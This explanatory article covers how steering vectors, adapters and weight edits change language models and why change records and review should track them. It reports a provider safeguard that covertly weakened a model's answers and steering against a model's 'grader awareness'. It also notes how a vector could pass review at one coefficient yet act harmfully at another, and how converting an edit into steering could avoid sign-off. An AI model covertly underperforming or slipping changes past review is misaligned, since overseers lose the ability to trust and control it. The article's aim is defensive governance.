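# Change Management and Provenance Records for Steering Vectors, Adapters and Weight Edits

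## What are steering vectors, adapters and weight edits?

Steering vectors, adapters and weight edits are three ways of changing how a trained language model behaves without retraining the whole model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's internal computation while the model runs. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. A weight edit overwrites some of the original weights. In each case most of the model stays the same, and its name often does too, so two people who believe they are using the same model may be getting answers from different versions of it.

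These changes are harder to track than changes to ordinary software. A programmer can read a changed line of code and get some idea of what it does, but nobody can look at the numbers in a steering vector, adapter or weight edit and tell what effect they have.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file and stay the same for every user and every question. Most weights belong to matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers, x, by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns produces another list of the same length, Wx.

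Activations are the numbers that the model computes between its input and output. They vary with the input and are lost when the computation ends unless somebody saves them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as vectors that encode the model's internal state but are opaque to a human reader as raw numbers. A steering vector is the same kind of list and is equally opaque.

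Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. If h is the vector that enters a layer and f(h) is what the layer computes from it, the next layer receives h + f(h). Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, anything added by an early layer, or by an engineer, remains in the sum for later layers to use.

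Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The vector is a column of a weight matrix, so only the activation changes with the text. Shone and Dunlap therefore treat a neuron as a kind of steering vector that the context switches on and off.

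### The three modifications

Steering changes an activation and leaves every weight alone:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient. A larger α steers the model more strongly, and a negative α steers it in the opposite direction.

A common way to find v requires no training. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes the average activation over one group of test items, subtracts the average over the remaining items, and scales the difference to length one. During generation, the software then adds αv at layer 40, about halfway through the network, at every token position. The experiment also includes runs with α set to zero, which removes the steering term. Any remaining difference from the original responses must then come from drift between the reference weights and the software that first served the model. An operator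 who wants to know whether a steering vector caused a change in production needs the same control.

The effects of steering are more complicated than the formula may suggest. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that steering can help on some inputs and do harm on others. Steering the same layers for every input can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and steering too strongly can make the text less fluent.

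An adapter changes what a weight matrix does, through a second term that engineers can store separately. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the effective matrix is

W' = W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. With rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts B and A while W keeps its values. When an input x arrives, A compresses it to eight numbers, B expands those eight back to 4,096, and the software adds the result to Wx. However long the training runs, the adapter's contribution to this matrix's output can therefore vary in at most eight independent directions. That restriction is the price of the small file. An operator can leave BA as a separate file and detach it at will, or merge it, which means adding BA into W and storing only the sum.

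A weight edit has the most general formula:

W' = W + Δ

Δ can be any matrix of the same shape as W. It may change a few entries or all of them, and it may come from optimisation, a calculation or a short program. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the procedure in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. Astra inspected Qwen's answers and confirmed that Qwen often got stuck in loops. Astra then wrote short synthetic texts with and without repetition, used them to derive a direction that isolates looping, and used that direction to change the MLP output matrices at selected places. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is equivalent to a form of steering whose strength depends on the current activations.

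In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a broader notation that covers all of these. They write steering as a change from h to h + δh and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as a change from W to W + δW. Here δh may depend on the input, whereas δW is constant once training ends. The steering formula above, with its fixed v and α, is the simplest form of steering in this notation.

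### How much each form takes to store

The table compares one steering vector with an adapter and a weight edit in a hypothetical model whose residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token. The adapter and the edit each apply to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The sizes in the last column assume two bytes per number, a common precision for stored weights.

| Modification | Formula | Numbers to store | File size |
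|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | h' = h + αv | 4,096 | about 8 kB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 8 | W' = W + BA | 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 | about 131 kB |
| Weight edit, whole matrix rewritten | W' = W + Δ | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 | about 34 MB |

The adapter is 16 times the size of the vector, and the rewritten matrix is 256 times the size of the adapter. Modifications often apply to more than one part of a model. A rank-8 adapter on four such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 8.4 million numbers, or about 17 MB, while rewriting the same 128 matrices in full would take 2.1 billion numbers and more than 4 GB. An edit can also be much smaller than the table suggests. If Δ is the product of one column and one row, 8,192 numbers describe it completely. But this saves space only if whoever made the edit saved Δ separately. The edited model file contains only W', and recovering Δ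 from it requires a copy of W.

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much review it needs. An eight-kilobyte change fits in a configuration file, which many companies let a single engineer edit, yet it can affect every answer the model gives.

### Change management and provenance

Change management is the set of rules for who may change what in a running system and which checks must come first. Provenance is the recorded origin of an artifact. For a steering vector, that would include the example texts used to compute it, the model and layer that supplied the activations, who computed it and when. An organisation can have one without the other. A team may document a vector thoroughly but switch it on without asking anyone, or a committee may approve a vector without knowing which texts produced it.

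A model's name does not settle which weights or which configuration is in use, as Anthropic's release of June 2026 illustrates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5's configuration also changed within days, while its name stayed the same. It went on sale on 9 June with a safeguard that quietly weakened its answers to requests about building frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company announced a reversal the next day, after protests from researchers. The *System Card* as revised on 11 June describes a different safeguard, which in Anthropic's own apps passes such requests to an older model and notifies the user.

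Suppose a customer's logs for that week contain only the words "Claude Fable 5". The customer cannot tell from the logs which safeguard was in force for a given request, who approved the switch, or how Anthropic made the first version. The customer cannot find this information in the card's changelog either. Anthropic noted there that it had updated the safeguard's behaviour, but gave no identifier for either version and no time for the switch.

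### Who uses each form

Adapters are the most routinely used of the three. A company with many customers can keep one base model in memory and attach each customer's adapter only to that customer's requests, which costs far less than running a separate copy of the model for each. Direct weight edits are mostly made in research on open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, although an operator who merges an adapter into a model also changes its weight matrices.

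Many researchers and developers use steering. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) presents an open-source toolkit from IBM for building steering methods and comparing them on a given task. Anthropic steers its own models in pre-release tests. The *System Card* for Mythos 5 describes an experiment in which the company steered against "grader awareness", the model's internal representation of being graded, and found that the model communicated differently in coding tasks. There is much less public evidence on whether any large provider steers the models it sells.

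An early public example of steering is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024 Anthropic let visitors to claude.ai, its consumer chat site, talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened one "feature", an internal pattern that becomes active at mentions or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked how to spend ten dollars, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic said it had changed the model's activations directly, rather than adding an instruction to the prompt or fine-tuning the model. The demonstration was online for 24 hours, and visitors had to click a bridge logo to reach it. Anthropic also warned them that the model might behave in jarring ways. The case therefore shows that steering can run on a consumer site, but it is not evidence that Anthropic relied on steering for its ordinary service.

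Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet by adding a constant along each feature's direction in the residual stream. The model kept most of its accuracy on a broad knowledge test at steering factors between −5 and 5, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. Even within the range, steering had unexpected effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and also raised its age bias, which the label didn't suggest, by 13%. The researchers concluded that anyone deploying a steered model would first need to evaluate it carefully.

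By January 2026 the technique had improved, but it had not clearly moved from research into production. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in three open-weight models that tracks how far a model is behaving as its usual assistant character. The paper's intervention, activation capping, is a conditional variant of h + αv. It leaves an activation alone while its position along the direction is within a normal range, and pushes it back when it moves outside that range. On two of the models, the best settings cut the success of persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules by giving it a character to play) by about 60%, without loss on the capability tests. The paper still lists "productionizing such interventions" among the open challenges. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gives the remark some weight,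 but it concerns a research method and doesn't establish what the company runs.

Reading activations in production is better documented than changing them. The January 2026 research highlights in *AI Safety at the Frontier* reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed systems that begin with activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal state for jailbreaks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) puts monitoring and finding root causes at the centre of the Anthropic team's current work. A probe measures h without changing it, so its presence in a product is not evidence of steering.

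The first version of the Fable 5 card comes closest to a provider stating that it steers a production model. Willison (2026) preserved the passage, in which Anthropic wrote that a hidden safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". LoRA is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic's launch post omitted this category of safeguard, so customers had to find it in a 319-page document.

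This is stronger evidence than anything from 2024 or 2025 because it concerns a flagship product rather than a demonstration. It is still not proof, because "methods such as" introduces possibilities and Anthropic did not specify which it used. In the revised card, Anthropic confirmed that the original safeguard "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe a steering vector, an adapter or, arguably, an altered prompt. It also disclosed that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures.

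A provider has named steering vectors as a possible part of a live safeguard, but it withdrew the safeguard within days, and outsiders cannot establish whether the safeguard used any vectors. Guidance on managing steering in production therefore has to rely largely on analogies with adapters, retrained models and system prompts, about which companies have published far more.

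## Can the same change take all three forms?

An engineer can write some changes as a weight edit, an adapter or a steering term, and the model will give the same answers in each case. The best-documented example is GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) presented as a weight edit. By the end of that month, other researchers had rewritten it as steering, rebuilt it with a standard optimisation method and produced rival edits in other parts of the model. This research used a small open model, so it applies to commercial services only by analogy.

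### How Astra made the edit

Qwen's loops occur in its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues at MIT asked Astra to improve Qwen's mathematics without gradients, which are normally used to calculate how to adjust each weight during training. Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded and could run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of problems or texts.

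*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra computed a "loop direction" from four pairs of its synthetic texts. In each pair, one text made progress on a problem while the other kept repeating the same steps. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. The loop direction u, a list of 1,024 numbers, is the average for the looping texts minus the average for the productive ones, scaled to length one like many steering vectors.

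Astra used u to change the last matrix of the MLP, W, in layers 15 and 19. W has 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns, and each column is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. For a column w_j, the product uᵀw_j is a single number that measures how much the column writes along u. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple of that amount:

w_j → w_j − α(uᵀw_j)u

With α = 1, the column no longer writes along u. Astra settled on α = 6, which reverses the column's contribution and makes it five times as large, so a column that used to write 0.5 along u now writes −2.5. Astra applied this edit only to the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u on looping text.

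Astra found these settings by trial and error on practice problems, where the unedited model scored about 9%. Editing every column in both layers raised the score to 33% at α = 1, 43% at α = 2 and 48% at α = 3, and the final version scored 55%. As a control, Astra tried a random direction, which scored 12.5%, so the gain depended on the choice of u and not just on disturbing the two layers.

On problems that Astra had not practised on, the edit raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the token limit from 93.0% to 33.1%. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had worked only on mathematics. The edit helped by reducing looping, which had been spoiling the IFEval answers too, and did not teach Qwen any mathematics. With Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra raised the MATH-500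 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

### One change in three notations

For each edited column, let v_j = −α(uᵀw_j), and for every other column let v_j = 0. Here v is a list of column coefficients, while u does the job of the steering vector. Each column then changes by v_j times u. Placed side by side, the 3,584 column changes form the matrix

ΔW = uvᵀ

whose entry in row i and column j is u_i × v_j. It has rank one, because every column is a multiple of the same vector.

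An operator could serve the edit as a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the original Qwen. If the adapter's B is u, with 1,024 rows and one column, and its A is vᵀ, with one row and 3,584 columns, then BA = uvᵀ.

For the steering form, let a be the list of the 3,584 neuron activations for one token. The original MLP adds Wa to the residual stream. The edited one adds

(W + uvᵀ)a = Wa + (v·a)u

where v·a is a single number. Software that leaves every weight alone and adds (v·a)u after the MLP therefore gives the same result. Suppose a neuron's column used to write 0.5 along u, so that v_j = −6 × 0.5 = −3, and suppose its activation is 2. The neuron used to contribute +1 along u and now contributes −5. The steering term supplies the difference, −3 × 2 = −6.

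The coefficient v·a varies from token to token, so Wang and colleagues call the edit context-dependent steering. The software has to compute the coefficient during the steered run, because steering at layer 15 changes what reaches layer 19. It also has to steer at every token position, including those in the prompt, because edited weights act on all of them. All later layers then receive the same input as they would with edited weights, and only rounding can make the outputs differ.

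The forms differ greatly in size. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, inspected the published file and found that 130,188 stored weights differ from the original, slightly fewer than the 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 that Astra edited. Anyone who knows the structure can record the same change in 1,152 numbers, using one direction of 1,024 entries and 128 column coefficients.

Syed confirmed that the change to each matrix has rank one, but measured an absolute cosine similarity of 0.85 between the directions in the two layers, where identical directions would give 1. Barry's account uses a single direction, u, but this measurement suggests that an exact record needs two. An auditor who rebuilt the edit from the prose description alone might get a slightly different model, and should compare the result with the file.

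| Record of the same edit | Numbers stored | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Complete edited model | 873 million | about 1.7 GB |
| Changed weights only | 130,188 | about 260 kB |
| Rank-1 LoRA adapter on two matrices | 2 × (1,024 + 3,584) = 9,216 | about 18 kB |
| Two directions and 128 coefficients | 2,176 | about 4.4 kB |
| One direction and 128 coefficients | 1,152 | about 2.3 kB |

The sizes leave out the positions of the changed weights or columns, which the shorter records also need.

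### Where the equivalence stops

Merging turns any LoRA adapter into a weight edit. A weight edit can be converted exactly into an adapter only if the adapter's rank is high enough, and such an adapter may not save space. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 further editing searches with Astra in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*. In one, Astra switched off an attention head, which moves information between tokens, by setting 256 columns of a 1,024 by 2,048 matrix to zero. An exact adapter would generally need rank 256, so its two matrices would hold 786,432 numbers, three times the 262,144 weights that Astra changed.

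A constant steering vector cannot be written as a matrix change. It adds the same vector, s, at every token, whereas a matrix change adds ΔWa, which doubles when the activations, a, double. The exact counterpart of s is a bias, a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights, giving Wa + s. Qwen3.5's linear layers have no biases, so to store s as one, an engineer would have to change the model's design as well as its weights.

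Syed approximated fixed vectors with a weight edit, without using a bias. Some of Qwen's internal channels stay near an average value μ from token to token, so changing such a channel's weight column by Δ adds roughly μΔ at every token. Syed trained four of these columns in the first three layers, then removed the edit and added three fixed vectors to the original model. The model with the vectors agreed with the edited model on the most likely next token in 98.1% of cases, compared with 93.2% for the unmodified model. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the edit and 11.5% with neither. But it finished only 57 answers with the vectors, compared with 69 with the edit, so a team that replaced one with the other would have to test again.

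Steering before the MLP is equivalent to a weight change in a looser sense. In the MLP design that most current models use, the neuron activations are

a = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

where h is the vector that enters the MLP, W_g and W_u are its inner matrices, φ is a curved function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The output is Wa, as before. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila and colleagues compare a small change to h with small changes to the three matrices. To first order, which means ignoring terms that depend on the square of the change, the effects on the output have the same form except for one term, (ΔW)a. That term comes from changing the output matrix. Steering before the MLP misses it, but steering after the MLP can supply it.

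Astra's edit consists entirely of that term. The output is a plain multiplication by W, so there is no remainder and the equivalence is exact even at α = 6. A change to W_g or W_u passes through the curved function first. If an engineer approximates it by steering h, doubling the size of the change roughly quadruples the first-order formula's error.

Adila and colleagues also describe a difference that holds for changes of any size. Linear steering at the end of a layer acts on the sum of the MLP's input and output, while changing the MLP's output matrix affects only its output. In general, neither method can reproduce the other's effect, and training both together gave up to 3.8% better performance than training either alone.

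### Was it "native" weight editing?

Takehi and colleagues wrote that Astra had fixed the loops by "natively editing 0.016% of the weights". The next day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that this wording conflates two kinds of experiment. In some of the MIT team's tests, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, Astra worked from raw numbers without tools. But for Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems, as a human engineer might.

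Wang and colleagues likewise argue that Astra applied known steering practice to cleverly chosen synthetic data, and their experiments support this. They trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength of the push along u, as v does in the formula above, and it improved on Astra's edit. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a considerably more effective direction than Qwen's real output.

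The measurements are better supported than the slogan. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the MIT team released every prompt, reply and piece of code, and that a Hugging Face engineer rebuilt the edited model from the logs and tested it again. Maier objects that the team did only one run for each budget. The run with 25 forward passes reached just 14.1% on MATH-500, and without repeat runs nobody knows how much a second run with 50 would differ. The team also did not compare the edit with other sampling settings or with standard tools for removing a direction.

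The critics have the better case on method, because Astra got u by contrasting activations and could not have found it by reading weights alone. Yet the file the team published is a weight edit by any definition. A change record containing only the word "steering" or "weight edit" would be accurate but nearly useless, since a reviewer could not learn from either term which eight texts produced u, which layer supplied the activations or which settings Astra rejected.

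### Similar behaviour from different weights

Astra's search took 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to find v, so Barry replaced the search for v with linear programming, a standard optimization method. The constraints require v·a to be strongly negative on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones. Within those constraints, the program minimizes the sum of the absolute values in v, which tends to leave most columns unchanged. Barry kept eight columns in each layer.

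Barry's edit, using Astra's u, changed 16,291 weights, an eighth as many as Astra's edit. In his tests it scored higher than Astra's edit on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9%) and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (69.6% against 68.2%), but lower on IFEval (59.7% against 61.9%). A version that took u from a simple repetition detector, without a language model, scored 47.8% on MATH-500.

The number of changed weights can mislead even more badly. Hu and colleagues had Astra search for a mathematics edit three times, starting from the same model. All three edits have rank one and affect the same matrix in layer 23:

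| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Rerun 1 | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Rerun 2 | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

A rule that required review above, say, 10,000 changed weights would have let the most effective of the three through.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the Qwen experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised MATH-500 from 6.7% to 58.1% with a different edit. Claude edited the model's final stage and left the loop direction unchanged. One part of the edit changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking. The other part scaled the final normalisation layer, multiplying the scores of all possible next tokens by the same constant. Operators normally get that effect from the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. When Kundu tested the scaling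 alone, it raised MATH-500 to between 20.9% and 22.1% and produced nearly all of the improvement on IFEval.

So part of this weight edit was equivalent to changing a number in a configuration file. Other settings matter as much. Syed measured 41.0% on MATH-500 for the unedited Qwen model with thinking mode switched off, a large improvement made without changing any weights or activations.

### Why review should follow effect

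A company might require two reviewers for a new model file but treat steering settings as configuration, which a single engineer may change. An engineer with a rank-one edit could then deploy it as the steering term (v·a)u and need only one signature. If the rule covered only adapters, merging the adapter into the base weights would avoid it. Teams convert models between formats for ordinary reasons such as speed, memory or compatibility, and a rule tied to one file type stops applying when they do, even if nobody intends to evade it.

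TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* already offers Astra's edit in the format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, with the weights compressed to roughly four bits each. The edited matrices have a different name in that format, and no file hash from the original release would match. TabbyML also labels the two models in its recorded comparison differently, and it compressed the base model using an "importance matrix" but the edited model without one. The recording therefore shows the combined effect of the edit and the difference in compression.

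A better rule is to review any change that can alter the deployed system's outputs. This includes steering vectors, adapters and weight edits, as well as sampling settings and the thinking switch. Reviewers can use numeric and behavioural diffs to work out what someone did. File size, rank and the number of changed weights can also help, but none of these three measures should exempt a change from review.

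The format does affect risk, because an operator can detach an adapter more easily than undo a merge, and input-dependent steering needs extra code that may fail on its own. These differences justify adding format-specific checks to the common ones. A company also can't use a change's effect to decide whether to test it, because nobody knows the effect before testing. It could instead record every change that might alter outputs, run a short fixed set of tests on each, and use the results to decide how much further review each change gets. This would cause some delay for changes that turn out to be trivial.

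Approval also has to cover the combination that will run. Under the MIT team's settings, Syed scored Astra's edit at 52.1%, counting only finished answers. Adding one of Syed's own edits at full strength lowered the score to 49.7%, while adding it at half strength raised it to 62.2%. Syed chose the half-strength setting on the test problems, so the 62.2% may be slightly too high. A reviewer still could not have learned from separate approvals of the two edits whether the pair was better or worse than Astra's edit alone, because that depended on the strength coefficient for Syed's edit.

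To discuss this question, reviewers need to know which files they are comparing. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), a later comparison of weight edits with LoRA, cites both Astra's checkpoint and the original Qwen model by exact revision hash. The two hashes identify the starting point and the result, whatever the change between them is called.

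## What must a steering vector's version record?

A steering vector's hash identifies only a list of numbers, whereas the hash of an edited model file identifies a complete model. The same list can produce different behaviour depending on how the serving software applies it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) demonstrates a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four coefficients.

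### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University and Google DeepMind, challenged the idea that directions in a model's activations correspond to high-level concepts, focusing on two claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept. The second, "composition as addition", is that a model represents two concepts together as the sum of their vectors. If both claims always held, changing a vector's coefficient would change only the concept's strength, and reviewers could safely approve vectors one at a time.

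In the first experiment, Hewitt found one direction, v, and four numbers, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢv steers the model for task i alone. One task is to answer neutral requests, such as one for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, in a way that another language model classifies as negative. In the second, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer the model for a different task, but whose sum steers it for an unrelated third task. Both experiments used common language models. Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting their entries step by step to make the wanted responses more likely, with a penalty that limits how far the model's predictions shift.

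A toy example shows how a single direction v can produce one behaviour at low strength and another at high strength. Let s be the amount of v in the residual stream, and suppose that two neurons in a later layer respond to it. Neuron A outputs s − 1 when s is above 1, neuron B outputs s − 3 when s is above 3, and each outputs zero otherwise. Suppose also that A − 2B drives the first behaviour and B drives the second. At s = 2, A is 1 and B is 0, so only the first behaviour appears. At s = 5, A is 4 and B is 2, so A − 2B is zero and only the second behaviour appears. A real model has many thousands of neurons with thresholds like these, and gradient descent can search for a direction that exploits them.

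One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt optimised them for the purpose, and so reveal little about vectors made by averaging activations. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. The objection needs a precise definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that one may exist, and that some directions may really be linear.

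The experiments prove that such vectors exist, but they don't measure how often an ordinary averaged vector changes task as its coefficient rises. Their existence is enough to matter for version control, because a registry may hold vectors of any origin, and somebody could deliberately train one that is harmless at the coefficient reviewers test and harmful at another.

Reviewers can't settle the matter by inspecting the vector either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Across four steering methods and five layers, the intended concept appeared among the top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoders may be partly responsible, but a reviewer with the same tools would still learn very little from the vector.

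### What a version has to fix

A version must record everything that determines what the software adds to the activations and where. Several examples come from Steer, a public demonstration by the research group at Ramp, an expense-management company. Visitors choose a concept and chat with a model that brings every answer back to it. When steered toward expense management, the model compares changes in the weather to reimbursement cycles.

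A version must record the hash of the base model because each entry of a vector refers to one position in that model's residual stream. According to Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, the team began with Qwen 2.5 7B, whose residual stream holds 3,584 numbers per token, and moved to Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376. Adding a Qwen vector to Gemma's activations would fail with an error. But a fine-tuned copy of Gemma has the same width as the original, and may even have the same name, so a vector made for the original would load normally and act on activations that nobody had tested it with.

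The layer matters just as much. Ramp found that steering early layers damaged grammar, while steering late ones often caused repetition. *Calibrating activation vectors using norm* reports that the length of the residual stream grows with depth, at a rate that varies between model families. A vector of fixed length is therefore smaller relative to the residual stream in a late layer than in an early one. Yet Ramp found the late layers far more fragile, so length alone isn't a reliable basis for choosing a safe coefficient for a new layer.

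The record must also state where within the layer the software adds the vector. Adding it before the layer's MLP changes that MLP's input, while adding it afterwards affects only later layers. Layer numbers can also be ambiguous, because some libraries count the input embeddings as item 0 in their list of activations and others start with the first layer's output. "Layer 20" can therefore refer to either of two neighbouring places.

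The record should include the coefficient even when the vector behaves linearly. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce the effect of Golden Gate Claude with an open model, found that only a narrow range of strengths works well, around half the size of a layer's typical activation. The record must also show whether the software rescales the vector, because a coefficient of 8 on a vector of length 1 has the same effect as a coefficient of 1 on a vector of length 8. At Ramp, abstract concepts such as "absurdism" tended to produce shorter vectors than concrete ones such as "marine biology", so the same multiplier could have little effect with one vector and be far too strong with the other.

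Some methods also control the length of the steered activation. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes spherical steering, which rotates an activation toward the vector without changing the activation's length. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the software adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The activation turns by about 27 degrees and its length grows to about 112. Spherical steering could turn it by the same angle and leave its length at 100, so the same vector file can be used for two different interventions.

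The effect can also depend on which tokens are steered. With a 2,000-token prompt and a ten-token reply, one method might steer all 2,010 positions and another only the last ten. The first method applies steering while the model processes its instructions.

Hewitt's second experiment shows why a version must record every other active modification. It must also record their order, which can change the result. If the software adds two fixed vectors at the same place, their order makes no difference except for rounding. But suppose one step adds 3 to an activation's component along some direction, and another caps that component at 5. If the component starts at 4, adding first gives 7, which the cap reduces to 5. Capping first leaves it at 4, and the addition then gives 7.

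Numerical precision belongs in the record because rounding can erase a small change. Between 256 and 512, the common two-byte format bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. If an activation has an entry of 300 and the steering term adds 0.4, the result rounds back to 300. In a four-byte format, the same term would change the entry. The version of the serving software also belongs in the record, since an update can change where and how the software adds the vector.

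### The data and method behind the vector

A version record must include the data and method used to make the vector. A server can apply the vector without them, but a reviewer needs them to judge whether to trust it. Ramp's system, for example, averages the differences in activations across about 70 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair have the same structure but different topics, such as tracking "every receipt" and tracking "every workout".

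*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions, and is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Scaling the vector to length one hides this information. If every difference has length one, the length of their average is

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)c)

where n is the number of pairs and c is the average cosine similarity between two differences. With 70 pairs, the average has length 0.71 if c is 0.5, but only 0.12 if c is zero, which means that the pairs have nothing in common. After scaling, both vectors have length one and look equally sound. A version record should therefore include c, or at least the data and code that would let a reviewer calculate it.

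A label such as "caution" can't replace this record. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) compared nine ways of extracting a steering vector in four open-weight models, using sources that included task instructions, the model's own decisions and personality descriptions. It found that largely separate directions control a model's self-reported appetite for risk and its behavior in a risk-taking task. Someone could therefore extract a vector from questionnaire answers, label it "caution" and deploy it in an agent whose decisions it hardly changes.

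Along with the data, the record should include the task on which the team tested the vector. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for personal writing preferences on summaries and emails and found that their effectiveness varied, so a good result on summaries is weak evidence that a vector will work on emails.

### How tuning multiplies versions

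Ramp's search for good settings shows how quickly versions accumulate. The team tried eight sets of layers in Gemma, five multipliers from 0.05 to 0.75, four concepts and eight prompts, which makes 1,280 generated answers. The layers and multipliers alone give 40 settings, and applying each to four concepts gives 160 different steered models. Many were nearly identical on paper and behaved very differently:

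| Layers steered | Multiplier | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 spread-out layers | 0.75 | 0% |
| 12 middle layers | 0.15 | 0% |
| 12 middle layers | 0.75 | 13% |
| 13 middle-to-late layers | 0.15 | 0% |
| 13 middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 57% |
| 12 late layers | 0.05 | 0% |
| 12 late layers | 0.55 | 83% |
| All 38 candidate layers | 0.35 | 73% |

Ramp chose layers 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47. With 32 answers planned for each setting and a language model as the judge, the search was too small to distinguish settings whose failure rates differ by a few percentage points. Ramp describes the search as a way to choose a practical default rather than to establish a general law.

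Even this careful account is hard to match to the product. Steer offers three strengths for Gemma, with multipliers of 0.55, 0.75 and 1, and the strongest is outside the range of the search. Ramp also tested its presets on various concepts, but the article doesn't link a result to each one. A results table covers Gemma 2 9B, which the article mentions nowhere else, and has no column for layers. If the article had identified the exact version used for each result, readers could tell which results apply to their model.

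Ramp describes Gemma as much more sensitive to steering than Qwen, yet its multipliers for Gemma are about twice those for Qwen. This is probably because Steer intervenes on Gemma at only five layers, while Ramp lists 16 steering layers for Qwen. Someone who copied the multiplier without the layers would get the overall steering strength badly wrong.

### How servers apply steering vectors

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, can't change activations by itself, so developers have written extensions. IBM's vLLM Hook takes its instructions from a configuration file. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, list the settings for steering as the method, the coefficient, the layers and the path to the vector. They present the tool as a way to patch a model "on-the-fly", without taking it out of service for retraining. That is convenient for operators,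 but it also removes the pause in which somebody would normally review a new release.

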